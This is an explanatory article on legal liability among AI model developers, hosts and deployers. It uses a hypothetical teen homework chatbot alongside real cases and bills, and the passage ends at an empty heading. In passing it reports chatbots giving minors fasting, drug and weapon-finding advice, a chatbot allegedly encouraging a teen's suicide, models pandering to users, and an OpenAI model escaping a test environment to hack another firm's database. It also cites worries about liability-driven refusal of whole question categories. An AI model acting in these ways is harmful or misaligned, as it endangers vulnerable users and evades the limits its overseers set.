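# Who answers for harmful AI outputs: model developers, hosting platforms and deployers

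## The firms behind an AI output and the ways law can make them pay

Liability for AI outputs is the legal question of who must compensate a person harmed by an AI system's text, images or advice. This question is harder for AI than for most products because several firms usually contribute to a single output. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) lists data suppliers, suppliers of computing power, model developers, hosting services, firms that adapt models and firms that build applications. Three roles matter most here. The model developer trains a general-purpose AI model, which can handle many different tasks. The host runs the model for others, usually behind filters, or offers it for download. The deployer builds the model into a product offered to users. "Upstream" means nearer to the training of the model, and "downstream"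 means nearer to the person who uses it or suffers the harm.

In a hypothetical case, Firm A trains a model, Firm B hosts it behind filters, and Firm C, a small company, uses it to build a homework helper for teenagers. A 14-year-old who uses the helper for biology asks it how to lose weight quickly before a swimming meet. The helper replies with a plan of near-total fasting, and the child follows it and ends up in hospital.

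Real study aids have failed in similar ways. ArnoldIT's blog post *AI and Kids* (2025) relays a Forbes test in which SchoolGPT, a chatbot that had tutored 31,031 students, gave the magazine instructions for making fentanyl. The Forbes headline also mentioned dangerous diet advice from AI tutors.

### From training to use

Firm A collects and cleans text, then trains the model to predict missing words across an enormous number of examples. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Before training, A could remove pages that promote starvation diets. But medical articles on fasting contain some of the same facts, and whether a text is harmful depends on who will use it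 and for what.

Next, A trains the model for safety. People rate the model's answers, and A trains it to give answers like those they rate highly. A also stages attacks on the model and trains it to resist them. Ratings are an imperfect guide because a rater may accept a fasting plan for a healthy adult without considering that a child could receive it. Models trained on ratings also tend to pander to the user, as Bengio and colleagues note, and here that would mean going along with the child's plan.

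Firm B then loads the model onto its computers and sells access through an application programming interface (API), a connection over which C's software sends text and receives the reply. B's filters are separate programs that check incoming messages and outgoing answers. They prevent many accidental harms, but they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Long conversations can also weaken them. In November 2026 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of seven chatbot toys. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), the safety filters of two toys became less reliable as the chats went on, and one of them, a $120 stuffed panda, listed ten places to look for knives at home.

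Firm C writes the system instructions, which the model receives before every conversation. These might tell the model to act as a patient tutor for pupils aged 13 to 17 and to send health questions to an adult. C may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of C's own examples, such as worked homework dialogues. Fine-tuning alters the weights, so it can undo safety training as well as add skills. Finally, before the child types a question, C designs the product, including age checks, limits on subjects, alerts to parents and a button for reporting a bad answer.

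| Firm | What it can see | What it can change | What it can still do after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, model developer | Training data, test results and known failures, but little about C's users | The weights, and so what the model tends to refuse | Train a better version; withdraw the old one if A still controls access to it |
| B, host | Requests and answers on its servers, as far as its privacy terms allow; the child's age only if C passes it on | The filters, and the rules for opening an account | Update the filters for all customers; close C's account |
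| C, deployer | Ages, chat histories and complaints, if it collects them, but not A's data or internal tests | Instructions, fine-tuning and product design | Change the helper or take it offline |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that no participant sees the whole chain. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them. Deployers are often smaller and less skilled, yet they adapt the model to the settings where people get hurt. Users know their own purposes best but may never hear of failures that upstream firms have found, probably because those firms keep them confidential. Some risks can't be traced to a single firm. If B's filter checks one message at a time and C's helper spreads a diet plan over twenty, the filter can miss the plan even though both products work as their makers intended.

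Upstream firms sometimes use the controls they have. OpenAI suspended the maker of Kumma, an AI teddy bear, after PIRG reported that the toy gave minors questionable advice, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy, the bear's maker and deployer, also updated its safety measures and quotes PIRG's later verdict that the toy was "better behaved".

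Both steps came after the toy was on sale, and checks before that point can be minimal. Futurism's *Model Behavior* describes how PIRG later signed up for developer access with several model companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers meant to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy-bear chatbot on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each. A firm in the position of A or B may therefore not know that C has young users because it never asked.

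### How the chain varies

*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) distinguishes systems that a firm builds in-house, systems that rely on another firm's API, and systems that a supplier builds or fine-tunes for a customer. ChatGPT is close to the in-house case, since OpenAI is its developer, host and deployer. *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reported that researchers from a watchdog group, posing as 13-year-olds, got advice from ChatGPT on getting drunk and hiding an eating disorder. A family with that complaint would not have to work out which firm to sue, and OpenAI can change the product without anyone else's cooperation. A year later it had a separate version for teenagers, described in *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026).

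The homework helper is one of the systems that call a paid interface. In practice, A often sells that access itself, so A and B are one company. The example separates them because a cloud firm may also serve a model it did not train, in which case one company controls the filters and another controls the weights. The chain can also be longer, with several deployers adapting the model in turn.

The firms' roles change most when the model is open-weight, because its developer publishes the weights and anyone can download, run and alter them. Suppose a stranger strips out the model's refusals and posts the altered copy on a download platform, and C runs that copy on its own machines. B's filters no longer protect the child, and A may not know that C exists. Bengio and colleagues note that platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model, which deters casual users, but that nobody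 can recall the copies already made or force their owners to install a fix. A's best opportunity to prevent harm therefore comes before release. Removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences that a developer adds afterwards, though the model may lose some useful abilities.

### What the family must prove, and who pays how much

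Under negligence, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the injury. The child's family might show that C never tested the helper on a health question from a teenager. The same claim against A is harder, because courts mostly limit liability to harm a firm could foresee, and the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of its uses. Wang and colleagues compare such developers to telephone makers, who are not liable for crimes that callers arrange. But Wang and colleagues do not conclude that developers should escape liability, because the few upstream firms still control core components and have great market power.

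Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. Under product liability, its most familiar form, the family would have to show that the helper was defective. Everyone in the chain of sale can be liable to the injured person, and the firms sort out afterwards who bears the cost. A component supplier, a firm whose part goes into another firm's finished product, is liable only if the part itself was defective, if building it into the product made it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in that work. Wang and colleagues expect this test to be hard to apply once C has fine-tuned A's model, because a court can no longer separate the part from the product.

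How much each firm pays also depends on whether liability is several or joint and several. Say the family's loss is $1 million and a court assigns 60% of the responsibility to C, 30% to A and 10% to B. Under several liability, each firm owes only its own share, so C owes $600,000, A owes $300,000 and B owes $100,000. If C is judgment-proof, meaning it lacks the money or insurance to pay, the family recovers $400,000 and bears the rest of the loss. Under joint and several liability, the family can collect the full $1 million from A alone. A then has a right of contribution, a claim against the other firms for their shares, worth $600,000 from C and $100,000 from B. If C can't pay, A bears C's share, or A and B both bear part of it where the law spreads a missing share among the remaining firms.

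*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) considers a chain in which separate companies supply the data, train the model, fine-tune it and deploy it. It finds that each company's causal share of the harm is hard to establish under existing joint-and-several rules.

Firms can also move the cost among themselves by contract. An indemnity is a promise by one firm to cover another's liability. If C gave B such a promise when it opened its account, B could pay the family $100,000 and claim the sum back from C, though the indemnity would be worth very little to B if C were bankrupt. The family did not sign that contract, so it can still sue B. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that contracts divide losses between deployer and provider but do not extend to the person harmed.

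Legislatures sometimes shield firms from liability. An immunity blocks a claim however careless the firm was. The best-known online example is Section 230, the US statute that protects internet platforms from most claims over what their users post. A conditional safe harbour protects a firm only while it meets stated conditions. Under a common condition, called notice and takedown, a host loses its protection if it fails to remove material after someone has told it that the material is unlawful. If such a rule applied to the homework helper, the first child's family would have no claim against B, but the next family would have one if B did nothing after hearing from the first.

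### Duties owed to a regulator

A firm can be liable to a victim only after an injury, but it can owe duties to a regulator before anyone is hurt, such as testing a model, documenting its limits and reporting incidents. A firm that neglects these duties may face a fine or an order to withdraw its product, but the fine goes to the state, not to the victim. Breach of a safety rule does, however, often help a victim prove negligence in court.

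Regulators can give different firms different tasks. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that changing the model blocks prohibited content more reliably than requiring every downstream firm to build its own safeguard. Other risks appear only once a model is running inside a particular product, and the developer cannot fully address those alone.

The EU's AI Act divides duties among firms in this way, but it uses "deployer" differently, to mean anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, outside purely personal activity. If a school gave the helper to its pupils, the school would be the deployer under the Act, C would be the provider of the system and A the provider of the model. A child using it at home would be neither a deployer nor a provider. Some research follows the Act's usage, including *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which classifies the parties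 to 1,901 AI incidents. Reed and colleagues call the Act's wording unhelpful and keep "deployer" for the firm in the middle, as in the homework example.

Public authorities can also take companies to court. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* as a test of whether laws written for human conduct can be used to hold a company accountable for what its models and agents have already done.

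### Kinds of harm

The fasting plan caused bodily injury, which negligence and product liability law typically cover. Other failures of the same helper would fall under other laws.

If an AI system falsely tells a pupil that a named teacher has a conviction for theft, the teacher may have a claim for defamation despite never having used the product. The teacher must show that a false and damaging statement reached someone else, and usually that the defendant was at fault to some degree. People have already brought defamation suits over AI output.

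Suppose instead that a pupil uses an image feature to make a nude picture of a classmate. Criminal law and removal duties matter more for sexual deepfakes, because the user acts on purpose and the victim may want the picture removed even more than they want compensation. The developer still has some influence, since image models trained on nudity are easier to misuse this way.

If the helper prints out a chapter of a textbook, the publisher can sue for copyright infringement, generally without having to prove carelessness. The publisher may also object to A's copying of the book for training, a complaint that doesn't depend on C's involvement. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) finds that the policy documents it surveys place the main responsibility on developers, and that none of the documents' enforcement mechanisms applies to deployers.

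Discrimination claims, by contrast, tend to fall on the deployer. If a school grades essays with the AI helper and it marks down pupils who grew up speaking another language, the natural defendant is the school, just as it would be the employer in hiring or the bank in lending. The fault shows only when someone compares the grades of many pupils.

Because of these differences, experience with one harm is only a limited guide to another. A host can undo much of the damage from an infringing chapter by deleting it, but deleting the fasting plan does not help a child who is already in hospital.

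### Five answers

Some would hold the deployer liable for the harm, some the model developer, and some the user, with the AI firms immune. Others would hold developers and hosts liable only after someone has notified them, or hold all the firms liable together and let them divide the damages. These camps disagree about which firm can prevent the harm most cheaply and how the other firms respond when one of them is liable. They also disagree about whether liable firms block too much lawful material and immune firms block too little harmful material, and whether the liable firm will have the money to pay and the victim the evidence to win.

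## The deployer should answer

Firm C chose to sell a homework helper to teenagers. Firm A had trained the underlying model, which could also draft contracts or translate menus, and Firm B hosted it for anyone with an account. People who would hold the deployer liable start from C's choice, because it put a general-purpose model in front of a particular group of users and created a particular risk to them. C knew that its users were between 13 and 17. Before launch, it could have tested the finished helper with a hundred questions about dieting, with its own instructions and age checks in place, whereas A and B had never seen the product. C also collects the subscription fees, so it can build the cost of injuries into the price. And the family already knows C's name, so they don't have to search the supply chain for someone to sue.

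A developer would struggle to do the same work in advance. Wang and colleagues note that when a firm builds AI for a single task, developer and deployer often work together and can foresee what might go wrong. A has no such partner. It could test its model on teenagers' health questions, but it would also have to test drug doses for nurses, wiring advice for homeowners and many other uses. Ramakrishnan nevertheless concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that developers should be liable for negligence, and US courts have begun to hear suits over such models, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Developers can't foresee every use, but some are easier to foresee, such as a teenager asking a chatbot about losing weight.

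### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The standard example of deployer liability is Jake Moffatt's small claim against Air Canada over two airline tickets. Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. A chatbot on the site said that travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards by sending in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions, applied for the refund within a week and then exchanged emails with the airline until February. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not settle.

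In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a complaint about the airline's chatbot as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

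Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its site against another. Air Canada's defence based on its contract terms failed because it never submitted them. Rivers estimated that Moffatt had overpaid by C$650.88 and awarded that amount. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

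Lawyers differ on how significant the decision is. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental step beyond earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. In a message to fellow legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, and Business Law Today points out that the tribunal is not a court. A bigger limitation, for deciding who in the chain should pay, is that no supplier of the chatbot was a party to the case. Air Canada also did not say what kind of chatbot it was. Rivers therefore considered only whether the airline or the software itself was responsible, and did not consider the firm that made the software. He also found a lack of care without any evidence of how anyone had built or tested the chatbot. A deployer that had tested thoroughly might have a better defence,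 though it might have none if other tribunals follow his reasoning.

In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, published its final statement on AI harm. According to Bishop and Richards-Gaskin's (2026) summary, *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability*, an organisation may be liable for a chatbot's false statement if it presents the chatbot as communicating on its behalf or implies that the output is accurate. The Taskforce's statement also covers non-delegable duties, which an organisation keeps even when it hands the work to someone else. A hospital trust that bought a faulty diagnostic tool could not escape an injured patient's claim by blaming the tool's developer, but it could seek a contribution from that developer. Such duties are rare, but they can arise in schools, so a school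 that gave the homework helper to its pupils might be in the same position.

The same reasoning may apply to AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* predicts that courts will treat an agent as the deployer's instrument, because the deployer configured it, gave it credentials and presented it as acting on the deployer's behalf. The comparison is weaker when the agent decides for itself whether and when to act.

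### When the supplier of a part is liable

Whether A is also liable depends partly on the American rule for component suppliers, which a factory accident in Memphis illustrates. McArthur Davis worked on a line of metal presses at a Sharp plant. Komatsu, which supplied the presses, had fitted each with a light curtain, an infrared beam that shut the line down when anything crossed it. But another company had designed the line's layout to Sharp's specifications, with a robot in the beam of the last press, so the line could run only with that curtain off. Davis reached in to remove a piece of scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand.

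A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu, whose presses had not been unreasonably dangerous when they left its factory. The appeals court then asked the state's highest court whether Tennessee law contained such a rule. The answer, in the Supreme Court of Tennessee's *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al* (2001), was yes. The court adopted the version in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, under which the supplier of a sound part is not liable for harm from the finished product. There are two exceptions:

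- The part is itself defective, and that defect causes the harm.
- The supplier substantially participates in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and the product's defect causes the harm.

The second exception applies only if all its conditions are met, so a supplier that took part in the design is not liable if the design was safe. Wang and colleagues' shorter summary lists integration and participation as separate grounds for liability. Substantial participation includes designing a part to work specifically in that product, helping to alter the product so the part fits, and playing a large role in choosing the part. Building to a buyer's specification is not enough, and neither is technical advice on its own.

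The Restatement protects suppliers for a reason similar to the argument about foresight. Without the rule, every supplier would need the expertise to review every customer's decisions, even though the customer is already responsible for them. The Tennessee court cited a case in which a furnace maker was not liable when a worker fell into a pit his employer had left around the furnace. In another case it cited, a lumber supplier was not liable when bleachers collapsed, because the supplier did not know what the customer was building and had not recommended the inferior grade of wood.

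In the homework case, the family would first ask whether A's model was defective before C touched it. If the model produces near-total fasting plans even for a user who gives her age as 14, it looks like a defective part. If it refuses whenever it has the user's age, and C never passed the age on, then A is more like the furnace maker, and C is like the party that left the pit open. The family would also ask whether B's filter missed what B sold it to catch or C had switched it off. Under the second exception, A would not become liable by answering C's support emails, but it might if its engineers fine-tuned the model for teenage pupils and helped write the system instructions, and those changes made the helper unsafe.

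The rule has the awkward side effect of favouring suppliers that stay uninvolved in how their products are used. The lumber supplier was better off because it didn't know about the bleachers. A developer that asks who a customer's users are and helps design protections for them comes closer to the second exception than one that asks nothing.

Beatriz Botero Arcila, a law professor at Sciences Po, examines how far this body of law carries over to AI. Botero Arcila's *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) draws five factors from it:

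- the relative expertise of the firms
- the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient
- the context in which the system is deployed
- whether the supplier should have foreseen the specific use and risk
- how far each firm participated in the harmful outcome

In the homework helper case, these factors point to different firms. Context and participation point to C, which chose to serve children and designed the product. Expertise points to both, because A understands the model and C ought to understand pupils. The best stage for prevention depends on the failure. C can most easily pass on a user's age, but only a firm that trains the model can make it refuse more reliably across all products. A's position is weakest on foresight, given how many students already use chatbots.

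In a companion report that Mozilla (2025) commissioned, Botero Arcila proposes as a baseline that the deployer share liability with other firms along the chain where a claimant can show fault. Claimants would get easier access to evidence and a lighter or shifted burden of proof. EU law already goes further against suppliers in one respect. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective components and software.

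### Regulating use instead of development

Investors in AI startups defend deployer liability as part of a wider policy of regulating how AI is used. Perault (2025), writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argues that governments have long regulated technology "based on how it's used, not how it's made". The law punishes someone who attacks another person with a hammer, but it does not create a separate regime for making hammers. Congress likewise created no such regime for the protocols that carry internet traffic, while websites and users remained subject to the law. Perault also worries that duties on model-building would leave consumers with a few big developers, because large companies can assign dozens of lawyers to compliance and startups can't.

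a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* says what this means for deployers: a company whose AI tool discriminates in hiring should face civil rights law like any other employer. The firm's idea of "use" is broader than deployment, however, since it also includes the person who types the prompt.

The hammer comparison proves less than Perault needs, because a hammer maker is liable if a badly fixed head flies off. Even a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* accepts claims over defective designs where the plaintiff can show a safer alternative whose benefits outweigh its costs. The internet protocols are a poor match because they are shared technical standards, whereas A may run its model for every customer and can change how it behaves from one week to the next. The *Guide* concedes that developers and deployers are better placed than users to make a design safer, but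 objects that fear of liability would make them overcorrect by refusing whole categories of questions or giving blander answers.

Trade bodies take different sides depending on their members. In MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, Scévole de Cazotte of the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform stresses that features are "contingent on the way in which they are used", which fits the case for holding deployers responsible. The App Association, which speaks for small software companies that are often deployers, wants responsibility to depend on what each party knows and how much it can reduce the risk. Under that principle, C would be liable for missing age checks but not for a flaw that only A could know about.

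### The RISE Act and its rivals

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, is the clearest attempt to protect developers from liability under US law. It would make a developer immune from civil claims over AI errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the model's training data, test results and limits, and a model specification, which includes the hidden instructions that shape its answers. It would also have to tell professionals about known failures. The immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud. A developer could also lose it by failing to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure, but only for later harm that the missing update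 caused.

The bill defines "developer" so broadly that it includes any firm marketing an AI product under its own name. If a family doctor had used C's software to write the child's diet plan, both A and C could be immune and the doctor would answer. The bill's sponsor, Senator Cynthia Lummis, intends this result for professionals. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) describes them as "ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make". The bill would not apply to a child who consults the helper alone, because no professional is involved.

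Lummis introduced the bill on June 12, 2025, and it has not advanced since. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, a tracking page, lists no cosponsors and no later action. In June 2026 PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* still placed it in the Senate Commerce Committee, and LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2081* found no companion bill. It was meant to take effect on December 1, 2025, and will lapse if Congress does not act on it before the session ends in January 2027.

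The White House took up part of the idea in March 2026. Its national AI policy framework recommended that states not be allowed to penalise developers when a third party uses their models unlawfully (Steptoe, *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*). The framework is only a set of recommendations to Congress (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*).

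Proposals in Congress have since combined limits on state law with duties for developers. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a draft that would bar states for three years from targeting model development but require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in July and described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), would add audits and incident reports for the biggest developers. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that in September negotiators were debating a duty of care for developers, also aimed at catastrophic risks. None of these duties addresses ordinary injuries, such as harm to one child from a diet plan, so the case for looking to the deployer still holds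 for those injuries.

### What a small deployer can find out

C may be a company of five people. It cannot inspect A's training data, and A is unlikely to rewrite its standard terms for one small customer. C also sees little of the supply chain beyond the companies it contracts with, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues, cited in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), call the "accountability horizon". Gardhouse and colleagues add that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto end users, and that this can undermine safety when the party made responsible lacks practical control.

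Defenders of deployer liability answer that C needs information and a good contract more than access to the weights. If A disclosed that its model's refusals weaken in long conversations about food, C could shorten the sessions, add its own filter or buy a different model. Brown argues that reports must also go back up the chain to the supplier best placed to fix the fault. Contracts can then move some of the cost to A. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin expect contracts to be the most important legal framework in most commercial settings. But they also warn that a contract can limit or block a deployer's claim for contribution, and a five-person firm will probably sign whatever A offers.

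The camp is divided over disclosure. Lummis relies on it, while a16z counts compelled disclosures among the costs that hold startups back. The RISE Act offers developers immunity in exchange for disclosure instead of compelling it. Ramakrishnan gives this trade some support by warning that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. But the bill's 30-day deadline for reporting a new failure in an existing version starts only when the developer discovers it, so a developer that doesn't look for failures has none to report. And a developer that finds the fasting problem and lists it in its model card could keep its immunity without ever fixing the model.

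## The model developer should answer

If Firm A lists the fasting problem in its model card but doesn't fix the model, every company that builds on the model has to solve the problem separately. People who want developers to answer for harmful outputs think A should fix it instead. Firm C can instruct its homework helper never to give diet plans to children, but that protects only C's pupils. If A retrained the model to stop giving such plans to anyone who says they are 14, the new version would protect users of the homework helper, a fitness app and a recipe assistant, even where the product's maker never thought about dieting.

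A also knows more than C about how the model fails, because it runs the safety tests and can compare complaints from many customers. It usually has more money too. Ramakrishnan describes a handful of frontier AI companies that, with their cloud partners, are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of systems. One serious injury could bankrupt a company the size of C. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, made the moral argument at a hearing described in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). If a recklessly made AI product does serious damage, he said, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible".

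The case is weaker for open-weight models, because A can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. Fixing the problem in the weights also affects every customer, including a hospital dietitian with a good reason to ask about fasting.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known attempt to hold a developer liable followed the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida. He used Character.AI, an app in which people chat with fictional characters played by a language model. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted to the app, his mental health declined, and he died by suicide less than a year after he started using it. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that he had sexualised conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, and that the chatbot allegedly encouraged him to take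 his own life.

Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in October 2024. Character Technologies both designed the app and offered it to the public, so the court did not have to choose between a developer and a deployer in the claims against it. Google's position was closer to Firm A's. Former Google engineers had founded Character Technologies, and Google later licensed its technology, hired back key engineers and supplied it with cloud computing.

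Both companies asked the federal court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case, but on May 21, 2025, the court let most of it go ahead. The court had to decide whether product liability applied, because courts generally do not treat words, images or ideas as products. Garcia had complained about the app's design as well as its content, alleging that its makers had given the characters human mannerisms, had not checked users' ages, and had offered no way to exclude indecent material or report a problem. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) explains that the court treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from its design. The court reasoned that even if the conversations did the harm, the alleged design defects made them possible.

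Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet law, rejects this distinction in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that design choices are a form of expression. He also argues that a missing age check cannot be a defect, because the First Amendment bars the government from requiring age checks online. The Supreme Court weakened that last argument a month later, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites.

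The distinction could make it easier to sue C than A. C's choices are about features, such as an age check or an alert to parents. A mainly influences which words the model tends to produce, which looks more like content. A family suing A would probably have to argue that safety training is also part of a product's design.

### The claims against Google

The court let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component part. She alleged that Google had invented and first built the underlying model, contributed technology to the app, and substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. This integration, she alleged, made the app defective and caused her son's death. These claims follow the exception for suppliers that help design the finished product. Google replied that she had identified no proprietary Google part in the app and no substantial role in the integration.

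Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires knowing of another's wrong and substantially helping with it. To show knowledge, she pointed to Google's 2021 decision not to launch the model. Google employees had allegedly worried that users would read too much meaning into its text. The court held that this could support an inference that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

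Google's alleged help was cloud computing. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court found that Twitter did not aid a terrorist attack merely by running a service that terrorists could use like everyone else. The Florida court thought Google's case was different because its services went only to sophisticated customers and Google had tailored them to Character Technologies' needs. On that reasoning, Firm B would be safer selling standard access to the general public than designing a special service for C.

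The defendants also argued that users have a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. The court was "not prepared" to treat the model's output as speech at that stage, a position Goldman considers plainly wrong.

A ruling on a motion to dismiss settles very little, because the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Nobody had yet tested whether Google's engineers took part in building the app, or whether the app caused Sewell's death. Goldman points out that Google might have defeated the inference of knowledge by showing that it or Character Technologies had dealt with the 2021 concerns. The court also had no reason yet to divide responsibility between the two companies.

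In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case. The companies also agreed to settle related suits by parents in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to JURIST. Other judges can adopt the court's reasoning about products and components, but a trial court's ruling does not bind them.

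Goldman reads the ruling to mean that any company that offers a model for use in someone else's product might be strictly liable for the harm that product causes. He fears that model makers would then offer only their own products, which would stop other companies from building on their models or adapting them, and would further concentrate an industry that already has few large firms.

He raises this partly as a question and says he does not know enough about product liability to judge how new the ruling is. The ruling may be narrower than he fears, because Garcia alleged that Google helped build the app, and a developer that sells the same access to thousands of customers does much less for each of them. His warning also depends on a prediction about how suppliers behave, which the history of other component industries can help to test.

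### Strict liability, negligence or product liability

Advocates of developer liability disagree about what a victim should have to prove. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, favours strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review*. His proposal follows the old rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, under which a company pays for the damage however careful it was.

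Weil would use punitive damages to deter catastrophes. A catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns, so the threat of having to compensate the victims afterwards is too weak a deterrent. A court could instead add punitive damages in a smaller case if the developer's conduct had also risked a much larger disaster. They would rarely matter in a case about a fasting plan, but they might if an AI agent shut down one hospital's computers and could as easily have shut down a hundred.

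John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University whom JURIST quotes, objects that strict liability assumes courts know more than they do. He argues that courts see the person an AI system injured but not the people it helped, so they may discourage AI that is beneficial on balance. Ramakrishnan has a related worry about benefits that developers cannot charge for.

Suppose that each year a developer earns $3 million from a medical model, and the model is worth another $20 million to patients who pay the developer nothing. The model also causes $5 million of injuries a year that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Under strict liability, the developer loses $2 million a year and will withdraw the model unless it can raise its price. If it withdraws the model, society loses a net benefit of $18 million a year. Under negligence, the developer is not liable because it took reasonable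 care, so it keeps the model on sale, but the injured patients bear the $5 million.

Ramakrishnan therefore defends negligence, with two changes. The first would give developers a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person took them. Negligence law currently protects people from physical injury, but it covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, or a chatbot that distresses a child with sexual messages, the victim may have no negligence claim against anyone.

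The other change concerns proof. Under Ramakrishnan's "behavioral malfunction doctrine", a plaintiff who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A court might define a malfunction in several ways:

- The behaviour would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it.
- It violates clear expectations that society has about safety.
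- It contradicts what the developer intended, or should have intended, the model to do.

The jury could still decide that the developer had been careful. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been. In the homework case, the family could rely on the fasting plan and the child's statement that she was 14. They would not need an expert to reconstruct A's training, which would save them much of the cost of suing. This approach would help less in deciding whether A or C was responsible, because the same plan might come from a flaw in A's model or from C's instructions.

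The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that Hawley and Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers in a federal claim based on product liability principles. It would settle whether software is a product or a service, which Ramakrishnan finds no state court has clearly decided. The bill would also cover deployers that substantially modify an AI system or intentionally misuse it. If C fine-tuned A's model on its own examples, the family could argue that this was a substantial modification. If C used the model as A supplied it, the family's claim under the bill would be mainly against A, though C could still face claims under state law.

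However, product liability generally requires a commercial sale or distribution. Ramakrishnan points out that it would miss many harms from models that are stolen, released freely, or used only inside the developer's company. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database. OpenAI had not sold the model to that company, so negligence fits the case better.

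California has passed two liability statutes without choosing among these theories. One stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, and the other lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots.

### Mobley v. Workday

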